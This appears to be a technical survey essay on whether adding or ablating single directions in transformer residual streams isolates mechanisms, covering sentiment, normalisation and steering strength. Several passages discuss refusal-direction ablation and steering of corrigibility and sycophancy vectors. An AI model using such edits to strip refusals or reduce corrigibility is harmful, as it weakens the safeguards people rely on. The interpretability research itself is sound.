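# Do single-direction interventions in transformer residual streams isolate specific mechanisms?

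## The residual stream, directions, and what isolating a mechanism would mean

A single-direction intervention changes a language model's internal activity, or activations, along one line in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A researcher chooses a vector, adds it to the activations or removes it from them while the model runs, and observes how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers have used it to make models more or less likely to refuse requests and to make a positive film review negative. These edits take little compute and often work very well. It is harder to tell whether an edit that works also isolates the mechanism behind the behaviour.

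In this setting, a mechanism is the set of internal steps by which a model produces a given behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same way in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to mean the activations and transformations that together produce the behaviour. Isolating a mechanism would mean finding those steps and changing them while leaving the rest of the model's computation unchanged.

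### How a transformer carries information

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, whose "heads" move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately and non-linearly. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it.

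The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After layer $\ell$ the vector is a plain sum,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block.)

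After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row's dot product with the vector gives that token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability. The effect of adding a vector at this last step is easy to calculate. If the added vector points along the row for "great" and away from the row for "terrible", it raises the logit for "great" and lowers the logit for "terrible".

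The calculation fails at earlier layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that the stream is a sum, but each term depends non-linearly on the terms before it. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ at layer 10, the attention and MLP blocks in the next ten layers receive altered inputs and produce altered outputs, so the stream at layer 20 does not equal the old stream plus $v$. The additive architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that adding one vector will have only one effect, and only experiments can show whether it does.

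### Why directions

The transformer architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special role. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself. A direction, meaning a unit vector in the space, is a better candidate for representing a concept. The dot product of an activation with that direction would then measure how much of the concept is present.

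The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. Its best-known support came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are, and credit the distinction to Smith (2024). One good counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as the circle in which language models represent the days of the week. Most experiments rely on the weak form, which Lee and colleagues think is the more awkward of the two. Success with one concept in one model does not establish that the same approach will work for another concept or a later model, and no single failure counts against the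 weak form. A researcher looking for a sentiment direction can therefore conclude from the weak form only that one may exist.

There is still a decent argument for expecting linearity to be common, which is that a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas a non-linear code would take more layers to read (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that makes this argument, also demonstrates in small networks that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and earlier researchers had already suspected it. It matters a great deal for editing because the features can't all have directions at right angles to each other. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such directions, but for a number exponential in $n$ that are nearly at right angles. One toy model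 had five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

When the directions for two concepts overlap, an edit aimed at one also affects the other. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, for example, adding ten units along one direction also adds one unit along the other. How far this describes large language models is not settled. Barez and colleagues note that neurons responding to several unrelated concepts, the usual sign of superposition, can arise without it.

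### Where candidate directions come from

Sentiment is a convenient example because almost everyone agrees on what it is. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for it in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models. They filled the gaps in template film reviews with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"), and recorded the residual stream at the adjective.

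The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on the negative reviews from the average on the positive reviews. Another method trains a probe, a simple classifier (here logistic regression), to tell the two sets of activations apart, and uses its weights as the direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Tigges and colleagues also tried three other methods. The least similar pair among the five directions had a cosine similarity of 0.73, while a random direction had at most 0.024 with any of them.

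A probe's accuracy depends on how the researcher defines the variable. Lee and colleagues recount results from a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. High accuracy shows that a variable can be read from the activations, but the model may never use it.

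A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers name it after training by inspecting the texts on which it is active. One latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model more likely to write about the bridge. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well, so a latent with a clear name is still only a candidate, like a direction found by any other method.

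### Four claims about one direction

Once researchers have a candidate direction, they add or remove it (the next section gives the formulas), and some behaviour changes. Four different claims can follow from that change, and papers often conflate them.

| Claim | Meaning for a sentiment direction | Observation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adding the direction makes the text more positive or negative | The output shifts with the amount added, and random vectors of the same size do not shift it |
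| Necessity | Without the sentiment information the model cannot judge a review | Judgement fails after a removal that leaves no readable sentiment behind |
| Specificity | The edit changes sentiment and little else | Fluency, knowledge and neighbouring traits stay as they were |
| Uniqueness | No substantially different direction has the same effect | A serious search for rivals finds none |

Changing the sentiment direction is sufficient to change the sentiment of a model's output. Tigges and colleagues gave the model the start of an enthusiastic review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the direction. The continuations grew steadily more negative and remained coherent. In a more controlled test on Pythia-1.4B, they changed only the component along the direction, replacing it with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. This swap worked best with a direction they had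 optimised for its effect on the output, reversing the model's classification of every template review and of 53.5% of phrases from real reviews. With the difference-in-means direction, the figures were 82% and 17%. Random directions had almost no effect, so the sentiment directions have a real effect, though it is much weaker outside the templates used to find them.

It is less clear whether the direction is necessary. The same team removed it at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B and tested the model on real reviews that it had previously classified without error. Accuracy fell to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Since guessing would score 50%, about a quarter of the model's accuracy above chance survived. Tigges and colleagues mention two possible reasons, circuitry they may have missed and compensation by other parts of the model. The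 experiment measures how heavily the model relies on this direction, but removing one direction does not remove every trace of sentiment. Until someone does that, it remains open whether the model could manage with sentiment information held elsewhere. Some papers use a weaker definition of necessity. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) counts a component as necessary when removing it reliably damages the behaviour. The sentiment direction easily meets that definition, so readers have to check which sense of "necessary" a paper intends.

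*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the edit leaves fluency and ordinary performance intact. Control specificity means that it also leaves intact properties close to the target, such as politeness or formality when the target is sentiment. Robust specificity means that those nearby properties stay intact under changed conditions, such as adversarial prompts. Most earlier studies checked general specificity at best. The coherent continuations in the sentiment study, all from a single film review, are evidence only of general specificity.

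A random-direction control repeats an edit with an arbitrary vector of matched size, to test whether any disturbance of that size would do the same damage. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a sentiment axis from Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy at classifying sentiment by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions cut accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested. The control rules out the size of the disturbance as the explanation, but it does not measure what else the removal damaged. The paper appropriately describes its result as evidence about a direction in the representation, not about a circuit.

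Uniqueness is the claim with the least support. Five methods found similar sentiment directions, but all five used the same template reviews, and methods that start from the same contrast should be expected to find similar directions. Their agreement therefore does not prove that there is only one sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues themselves wonder whether they found a universal direction or only the main component shared by several more specific ones. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only structure behind it, or the whole structure.

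Comparing a vector with random ones is a weak test of whether its effect is unique, because random vectors rarely do anything. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector meant to induce a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the task vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task vector scored 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but three structured alternatives scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so the random control alone would have made the task vector's effect look more specific than it was.

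### What a change in behaviour establishes

By itself, a change in output after an edit shows little more than that the edit had an effect. Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrate this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They revisited an influential experiment in which researchers used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness, then added a vector at each of those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. With this method, editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing randomly chosen ones, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

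Wang and Veitch then trained edits to favour truthful answers over false ones, to find the best result an edit could achieve at each location. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit did about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. At 16 random heads, it was often just as good. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the full result, though none of the five had shown high probe accuracy. A trained edit has more freedom than a fixed vector, since it learns both what to write and how strongly to write it for each input. It shows what a location can be made to do, which may differ from what the model normally does there. A successful edit is therefore not enough to locate a mechanism, and the same reasoning applies to a successful direction.

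Joshi and colleagues make this point in terms of causal inference, using refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the site is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method had established. That judgement depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the gap more to immature terminology than to bad experiments.

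Most researchers combine three tests. They use a probe to show that the information is readable; activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to show that it influences the output; and ablation, which removes the component, to show that the behaviour suffers. When all three agree, researchers usually infer that the component represents the concept and that the model computes with it. The combination is better evidence than any one test, but Quirke added a fourth test and found that the first three don't justify that inference.

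The clearest case is a set of five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B that looked responsible for arithmetic with clock times. Removing them hurt performance on time problems far more than on other problems, task information could be read from their activations, and restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. Quirke then tested whether that head carried the instruction to add by copying its activation from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying from a problem that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something broader than the choice of operation.

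A related test used problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, where plus and minus were easy to tell apart along one direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction, however, produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts either way. These negative results are limited, because the full transfer test covered only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and in one of the two multiplication tests the added vector barely changed the output. Quirke therefore concludes only that the usual tests can all succeed without revealing a portable representation of the operation, not that models lack one.

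## How one direction is added or removed

Adding and removing a direction both change the residual stream along a single line, but they test different things. Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of its original value. Removing one sets every activation's component along that direction to the same value, so some activations change a lot and others barely change. Researchers must also choose the layers, token positions and strength of the edit, and each choice affects what the result can show.

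### Computing the vector

The usual candidate is the difference in means. With $h^+$ for activations on texts that have the property of interest and $h^-$ for activations on texts that lack it, all from one layer and position, it is

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h^+) - \operatorname{mean}(h^-).$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that both the direction and the length of this vector are meaningful. The length, $\lVert v\rVert$, is the distance between the two averages. Dividing $v$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat v$, which keeps only the direction. Some papers scale $v$ and others scale $\hat v$, so a strength of 5 can mean five times the distance between the averages or five units.

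*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which adds such a vector while the model runs. Subramani and colleagues had steered models with vectors in 2022, but they needed gradient descent to find each one. Turner and colleagues used only two short prompts, subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added this vector, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult wrote a declaration of love instead.

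A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because any two prompts differ in more than the intended property. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) therefore averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B, where the activations are recorded. Because the letter also changes the activation, the average isolates the behaviour only if A and B are the target answer about equally often.

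Adding $v$ to every activation in the negative class moves that class's average onto the other's, but doesn't change how the activations are spread around the average. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) note that this uniform shift is the least disruptive way to turn one class into the other only if the two have the same distribution apart from their averages. They found clusters in the activations of Llama and Qwen models, and controlled the models more effectively when they let the shift vary by cluster. A single vector may therefore be an average of several different shifts.

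### Adding, removing and replacing

Steering adds a multiple of the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Two prompts that differed along $v$ before the edit still differ by the same amount afterwards, so the behaviour can still depend on the prompt. Adding and subtracting the vector don't always have opposite effects. In Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, it was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted.

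Directional ablation first measures how much of the activation lies along the direction and then subtracts exactly that much:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The new component, $h'\cdot\hat v$, is zero for every input. The length of $v$ plays no part, and there is no strength to choose.

A component of zero along a direction does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Suppose the component averages 40 on texts without a property and 60 on texts with it. Setting it to zero puts it 40 below the average for texts without the property, which is twice the gap between the two groups. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object to zeroing on these grounds in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, because typical activations often lie far from the origin and the typical level of a behaviour is not "none". They propose measuring the component from a reference point instead, which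 makes the operation affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

The simplest such repair replaces the component with its average over some dataset. Marshall and colleagues' affine concept editing instead sets the component to its average over the class without the behaviour, then adds $\alpha v$. At $\alpha=0$ every activation gets the component typical of that class, and at $\alpha=1$ it gets the component typical of the class with the behaviour. In their work on sentiment, Tigges and colleagues swapped in the component from a different input, which keeps it within the range that the model produces without intervention.

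| Operation | Formula | Component along $\hat v$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | $h+\alpha v$ | Old value plus $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$ |
| Directional ablation | $h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$ | 0 |
| Replacement by the mean | $h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v+(\mu\cdot\hat v)\hat v$ | Average over a reference dataset with mean $\mu$ |
| Affine concept editing | $h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v+(\mu^-\cdot\hat v)\hat v+\alpha v$ | Average of the negative class, $\mu^-\cdot\hat v$, plus $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$ |
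| Swap | $h+((h_{\text{other}}-h)\cdot\hat v)\hat v$ | Value from another input |

The choice of reference point can determine whether an experiment works. When Marshall and colleagues set the component to zero in an RWKV model, the output was a jumble of digits and word fragments. The affine version produced fluent text from the same prompt. Setting a component to zero can therefore damage the output, but RWKV models are recurrent networks, so this result doesn't establish how often that happens in transformers. If a model's output collapses after ablation, that is weak evidence that the component was necessary, since the cause may be an unusual value rather than the missing information.

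Affine editing also gives a rough test of how much the component controls refusal. If it controlled refusal completely, fixing it would make refusal rates the same for harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the two rates became similar only when $\alpha$ went past the class averages, to about −0.5 and 1.5. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that the ablation may leave some information in place.

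### What normalisation does to everything else

A transformer block rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before processing it, so an edit along one direction changes what the block receives along all the others.

To remove the direction $\hat v=(0.6,0.8,0)$ from the activation $h=(3,1,2)$, we first compute the component of $h$ along $\hat v$, which is $3\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.6$. Subtracting $2.6\,\hat v=(1.56,2.08,0)$ leaves $(1.44,-1.08,2)$. The third coordinate is still 2, but the length of the vector has fallen from 3.74 to 2.69. RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama and Qwen models, divides by a quantity proportional to this length. The next block therefore receives a third coordinate about 39% larger than before, because its ratio to the length has risen from $2/3.74=0.53$ to $2/2.69=0.74$.

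In general, if $c$ is the cosine between $h$ and $\hat v$, ablation multiplies the length by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and normalisation then enlarges everything at right angles to $\hat v$ by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

In the example, $c$ is about 0.69. At $c=0.1$ the enlargement is only about 0.5%, so the effect matters mainly when the direction makes up a large part of the activation. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given activation, and removing it enlarges the rest by roughly 0.01%. Ablating a random direction therefore usually disturbs the activation far less than ablating a direction along which the activations have a large average. Replacing the component with its average instead of removing it avoids most of the shrinkage.

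Steering at a positive strength usually has the opposite effect. Adding $2\hat v$ to the same $h$ gives $(4.2,2.6,2)$, which has length 5.33, so the third coordinate after normalisation is 30% smaller than it would be without steering.

The older LayerNorm, used in GPT-2 and Pythia, also subtracts the average coordinate before it rescales. The figures would differ, but the same kind of effect occurs. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that LayerNorm maps a fixed feature direction to another fixed direction, whatever the context, and divides the feature's coefficient by the standard deviation of the whole activation. A later layer can therefore still read the feature along one direction, but how strongly it reads the feature depends on everything else in the stream.

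### What overlap costs

Normalisation affects even features at right angles to the edited direction. Features that overlap with it also lose part of themselves. Let $\hat u$ be the unit direction of another feature and $c$ its cosine with $\hat v$. Ablating $\hat v$ turns $\hat u$ into $\hat u-c\hat v$, whose component along the original $\hat u$ is

$$(\hat u-c\hat v)\cdot\hat u = 1-c^2.$$

Ablating a direction leaves 99% of a feature's component along its own direction when the cosine $c$ between the two directions is 0.1, 75% when it is 0.5, and 19% when it is 0.9. A slight overlap has less effect in ablation, which removes a fraction $c^2$ of the component, than in steering, which changes the component by $c$ times the amount added.

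That comparison covers only the other feature's own contribution. If an activation contains both the other feature and the target feature, $h=a\hat u+b\hat v$, with the target along $\hat v$, then a later layer that reads along $\hat u$ gets $a+bc$ before the ablation and $a(1-c^2)$ after it. With $a=1$, $b=5$ and $c=0.2$, the reading falls from 2 to 0.96. Only 0.04 of that drop comes from the other feature, and the remaining 1.0 comes from the target feature's overlap with $\hat u$. Removing this overlap could make the reading more accurate, or it could disrupt a later layer that had learned to compensate for it. The geometry doesn't determine which happens, so a researcher has to measure the behaviour that depends on $\hat u$.

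### One layer or all of them

Steering at one layer can be enough because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Ablation at one layer has no such lasting effect. Immediately after the edit at layer $\ell$ the component is zero, but the later blocks go on adding to the stream, and by layer $L$ the component is

$$h_L\cdot\hat v=\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k+m_k)\cdot\hat v,$$

where $a_k$ and $m_k$ are again the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. These outputs need not be at right angles to $\hat v$. If the stream holds related information along other directions, a later block can compute the property again and write it back along the very direction that the researcher cleared.

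Arditi and colleagues therefore ablate at every layer and position, both before and after each attention block, while they add the vector at one layer only. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) follows the same practice. Removal everywhere can also be a permanent change to the weights. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings, the replacement is

$$W'=W-\hat v\hat v^{\mathsf T}W,$$

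with the same correction for any output biases. No part of the model can then write along $\hat v$, and the result is identical to ablating during each run.

Single-layer ablation tests whether the model's behavior depends on what has accumulated along the direction by that layer. Ablation at all layers tests whether the behavior persists when no layer can use the direction. This is a stronger test of dependence, but it can cause unrelated damage in more ways, because the researcher computes $\hat v$ at one layer and the same direction may serve another purpose at a different depth. Neither version removes information stored along other directions.

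Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL and counted wedding-related words in the output. The vector already worked at the first layer, became more effective up to layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. Such a peak shows where the vector most influences the output. Wang and Veitch showed with trained edits that editing can work well at a place where the model doesn't normally do the computation.

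### Which token positions

Turner and colleagues added their vectors at a few positions in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the prompt, and Arditi and colleagues steered every position, including the prompt. The same value of $\alpha$ is therefore not comparable across these methods. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest strengths used in its experiments for four choices of position. In a Llama model, the limit was 80 when steering only the last prompt token or only the output tokens, 5 when steering every prompt token, and 3 when steering every position. The researchers chose these limits and did not measure them as thresholds, but the largest is more than 25 times the smallest.

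Varying the positions where a direction is removed can also show where the model uses it. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction only at commas, Pythia lost 36% of its above-chance accuracy on real film reviews, nearly half of what it lost when they ablated the direction at every position. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have gathered information about the surrounding words there and used it later. Ablating the direction only at adjectives would not have revealed this.

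Most methods steer every new token during generation, and *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) notes that this dense intervention makes the text less fluent as the change in behaviour grows. To intervene less, some methods steer a random subset of tokens, and others steer only when a trigger fires. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prefix steering, which applies a constant strength to the first $k$ positions and nothing afterwards, as well as schedules in which the strength decays. It also accounts for methods that set the cosine between the activation and the steering vector to a target value. These methods have to skip the operation to stop steering, because a target of zero would ablate the direction.

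Steering strength can also vary by token position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a written instruction as a form of steering that changes activations by different amounts at different tokens, and sets the strength at each token to imitate this. If this view is right, adding the same vector at every position only roughly approximates what an instruction does to the activations, even when the resulting text is similar.

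### How strength changes the output

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what increasing $\alpha$ does in a simplified model. The model has no normalisation and no layers after the edit, each context belongs to a single concept, and training has succeeded perfectly. The logits are then the log-probabilities of the training data, up to a constant, and adding $\alpha v$ changes the probability of each next token $z$ in a simple way:

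$$p_\alpha(z)\;\propto\;p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. A token that is characteristic of the target concept has a high $M$.

As $\alpha$ increases, a token related to the concept can become more likely at first and then less likely. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Steering keeps raising that average, and once it passes a token's own $M$, that token's probability starts to fall. Suppose that "ecstatic" has $M=2$ and a probability of 1%, "happy" has $M=1$ and 9%, and everything else has $M=0$ and 90%. At $\alpha=2.3$, each of the three has roughly a third of the probability. At $\alpha=5$, "ecstatic" has 94% and "happy" has fallen to 6%, less than it started with. Measured by the word "happy" alone,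 the intervention would seem to have failed, even though the output is more joyful than before.

The same model predicts the cost in general performance. For small $\alpha$, the average prediction loss rises by

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}(M)\right],$$

where the variance is over the next token and the average is over contexts. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of the loss, so a small step in any direction costs little and a step twice as large costs four times as much. Steering in either direction must therefore hurt on average. It can still help on particular texts. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions of sentences about weddings.

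Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven real transformers, which have parts that the theory omits, using twelve concepts. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, and the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around $\alpha=0$. The presence of the concept in generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

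If the researcher steers every position at a very large strength, the added vector makes up nearly all of the stream. The logits then approach those that the output matrix would give for the normalised steering vector alone, and the prompt has almost no influence. At $\alpha=200$, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter", whatever the question was. Such output shows which tokens the vector favours, but it is little evidence of how the model normally produces joyful text.

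Whether a steering strength is large depends on the activation's length. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, activations are typically 15 to 25 units long. Adding a 5-unit steering vector at right angles to a 15-unit activation produces a vector whose cosine with the steering direction is 0.32; with a 25-unit activation, the cosine is 0.20. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes how the residual stream grows longer with depth, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains that normalisation weakens a change of fixed size more where the stream is longer. A sweep that adds the same number of units at every layer therefore compares interventions of different relative strength.

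*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares steering Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed coefficient to two methods that control the shift more tightly. With the fixed coefficient, the measured distance from the target grew steadily with steering strength, to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. With the other methods, it reached only about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion. High fixed coefficients also reduced coherence.

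### Direction and length as separate settings

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes for these concepts were about as accurate when given only an activation's direction as when given the whole vector, but stayed near chance when given only its length.

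They then steered each activation to a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with the concept direction. If the activation has length $r$ and starts with cosine $c$, plain addition of the unit vector reaches that target when

$$\alpha=r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-c\right).$$

The strength needed to reach a given cosine is proportional to $r$, so no single $\alpha$ can give every token the same cosine. Adding the direction also lengthens the activation, by about 5% at $\gamma=0.3$ and 40% at $\gamma=0.7$ when the starting cosine is zero. Spherical steering rotates the activation to the same direction without changing its length.

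At high strengths, rotation at constant length raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, much more than addition to the same cosine did, even though the concept is in the direction. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated to $\gamma=0.7$ and made the result 20% longer, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target concept stayed within roughly 2.5 percentage points.

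They suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the concept. This explanation is incomplete, because lengthening the vector scales the concept and everything else equally, and the next block's normalisation removes the change in length. The benefit must arise when later blocks add their outputs to the stream, because those outputs are now smaller relative to it. All of these results come from edits at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

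*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Sai Teja, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between rotating activations in a random direction and stretching or shrinking them, with both changes moving the activation the same distance. In Pythia-410M, rotation increased the prediction loss 42.9 times as much as a change of length at a distance of 1 unit, and 5.4 times as much at 5 units. Length mattered more for subject–verb agreement. At 5 units, changes of length cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotations cut it only to 87.9%. Consistent with the loss result, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that scrambling the orientation of one component of the stream disrupts the output far more than shrinking it does.

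The pattern depends on the model, however. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length raised the prediction loss about five times as much as rotations did. Vardhan and Sai Teja suspect that the type of normalisation causes this difference, but they did not isolate its effect.

Directional ablation always changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In the worked example, it rotates the activation by 44 degrees and shortens it by 28%. To test whether a change in behaviour came from removing the concept or from shortening the activation, a researcher can rescale the ablated activation to its original length and run the test again.

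## Mathematical arguments and constructed counterexamples

Adding or removing a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction to produce that behaviour. Many different directions can have the same effect on the output. One direction can produce unrelated behaviours at different strengths, and an edit can activate a pathway to the output that is inactive when the model runs normally. Linear algebra alone shows that some of this is possible, and researchers have built examples in real language models.

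### Many directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering experiments at a single layer cannot single out one vector as the correct one. Let $F$ be the function that the later layers compute, from the activation $h$ at the edited layer to the logits. For a small enough change,

$$F(h+\alpha v)\approx F(h)+\alpha Jv.$$

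The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. Each entry measures how fast one logit changes with one coordinate. Suppose that some non-zero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$. Then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ change the logits by the same amount, to first order. So does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect. The vectors that $J$ sends to zero make up its null space.

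Take a stream with three dimensions and a vocabulary of two tokens:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_0=(2,1,-1).$$

Steering with $v=(1,0,0)$ raises the first logit by 1 and does not change the second. Steering with $v-v_0=(-1,-1,1)$ has the same effect on both logits, although its cosine similarity with $v$ is −0.58. Two steering vectors with the same effect on the logits can therefore point in largely opposite directions.

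This Jacobian has more columns than rows, so its null space must contain nonzero vectors. A language model's Jacobian has more rows than columns, with perhaps 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions still have almost no effect on the logits, because networks tend to respond strongly to only a few directions. That is plausible, but "almost no effect" is a weaker property than $Jv_0=0$, because a large enough multiple of such a direction will change the output.

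GPT-2 and Pythia have one exact null direction, the vector whose coordinates are all equal. LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate before every block and again before the output matrix, so adding the same number to every coordinate does not change what the blocks or the output matrix compute, at any strength and for any prompt. No steering vector in these models is therefore unique, because adding a multiple of the null direction gives a different vector with the same effect. This non-uniqueness is harmless, since the added part does nothing and both vectors work through the same later steps. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average, so they have no such guaranteed direction.

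The argument also requires the null space to be the same for every prompt, but the Jacobian depends on $h$, which depends on the prompt. At the last layer of a model with RMSNorm, for example, lengthening $h$ doesn't change the logits, so $h$ lies in the null space. Adding that $h$ to a second prompt's activation will usually change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath define the null space without mentioning the prompt, then conclude that the equivalence holds for all prompts and all strengths. That conclusion would require the proof to use only vectors that lie in every prompt's null space.

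The null space shared by several prompts can be much smaller than any single prompt's null space. Suppose that the null space of each prompt's Jacobian has 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions. If these spaces are oriented independently, two of them share 1,904 dimensions, three share 808, and four share none. Real Jacobians are not independent, because the same weights produce all of them, so the shared space could be larger, and its size has to be measured.

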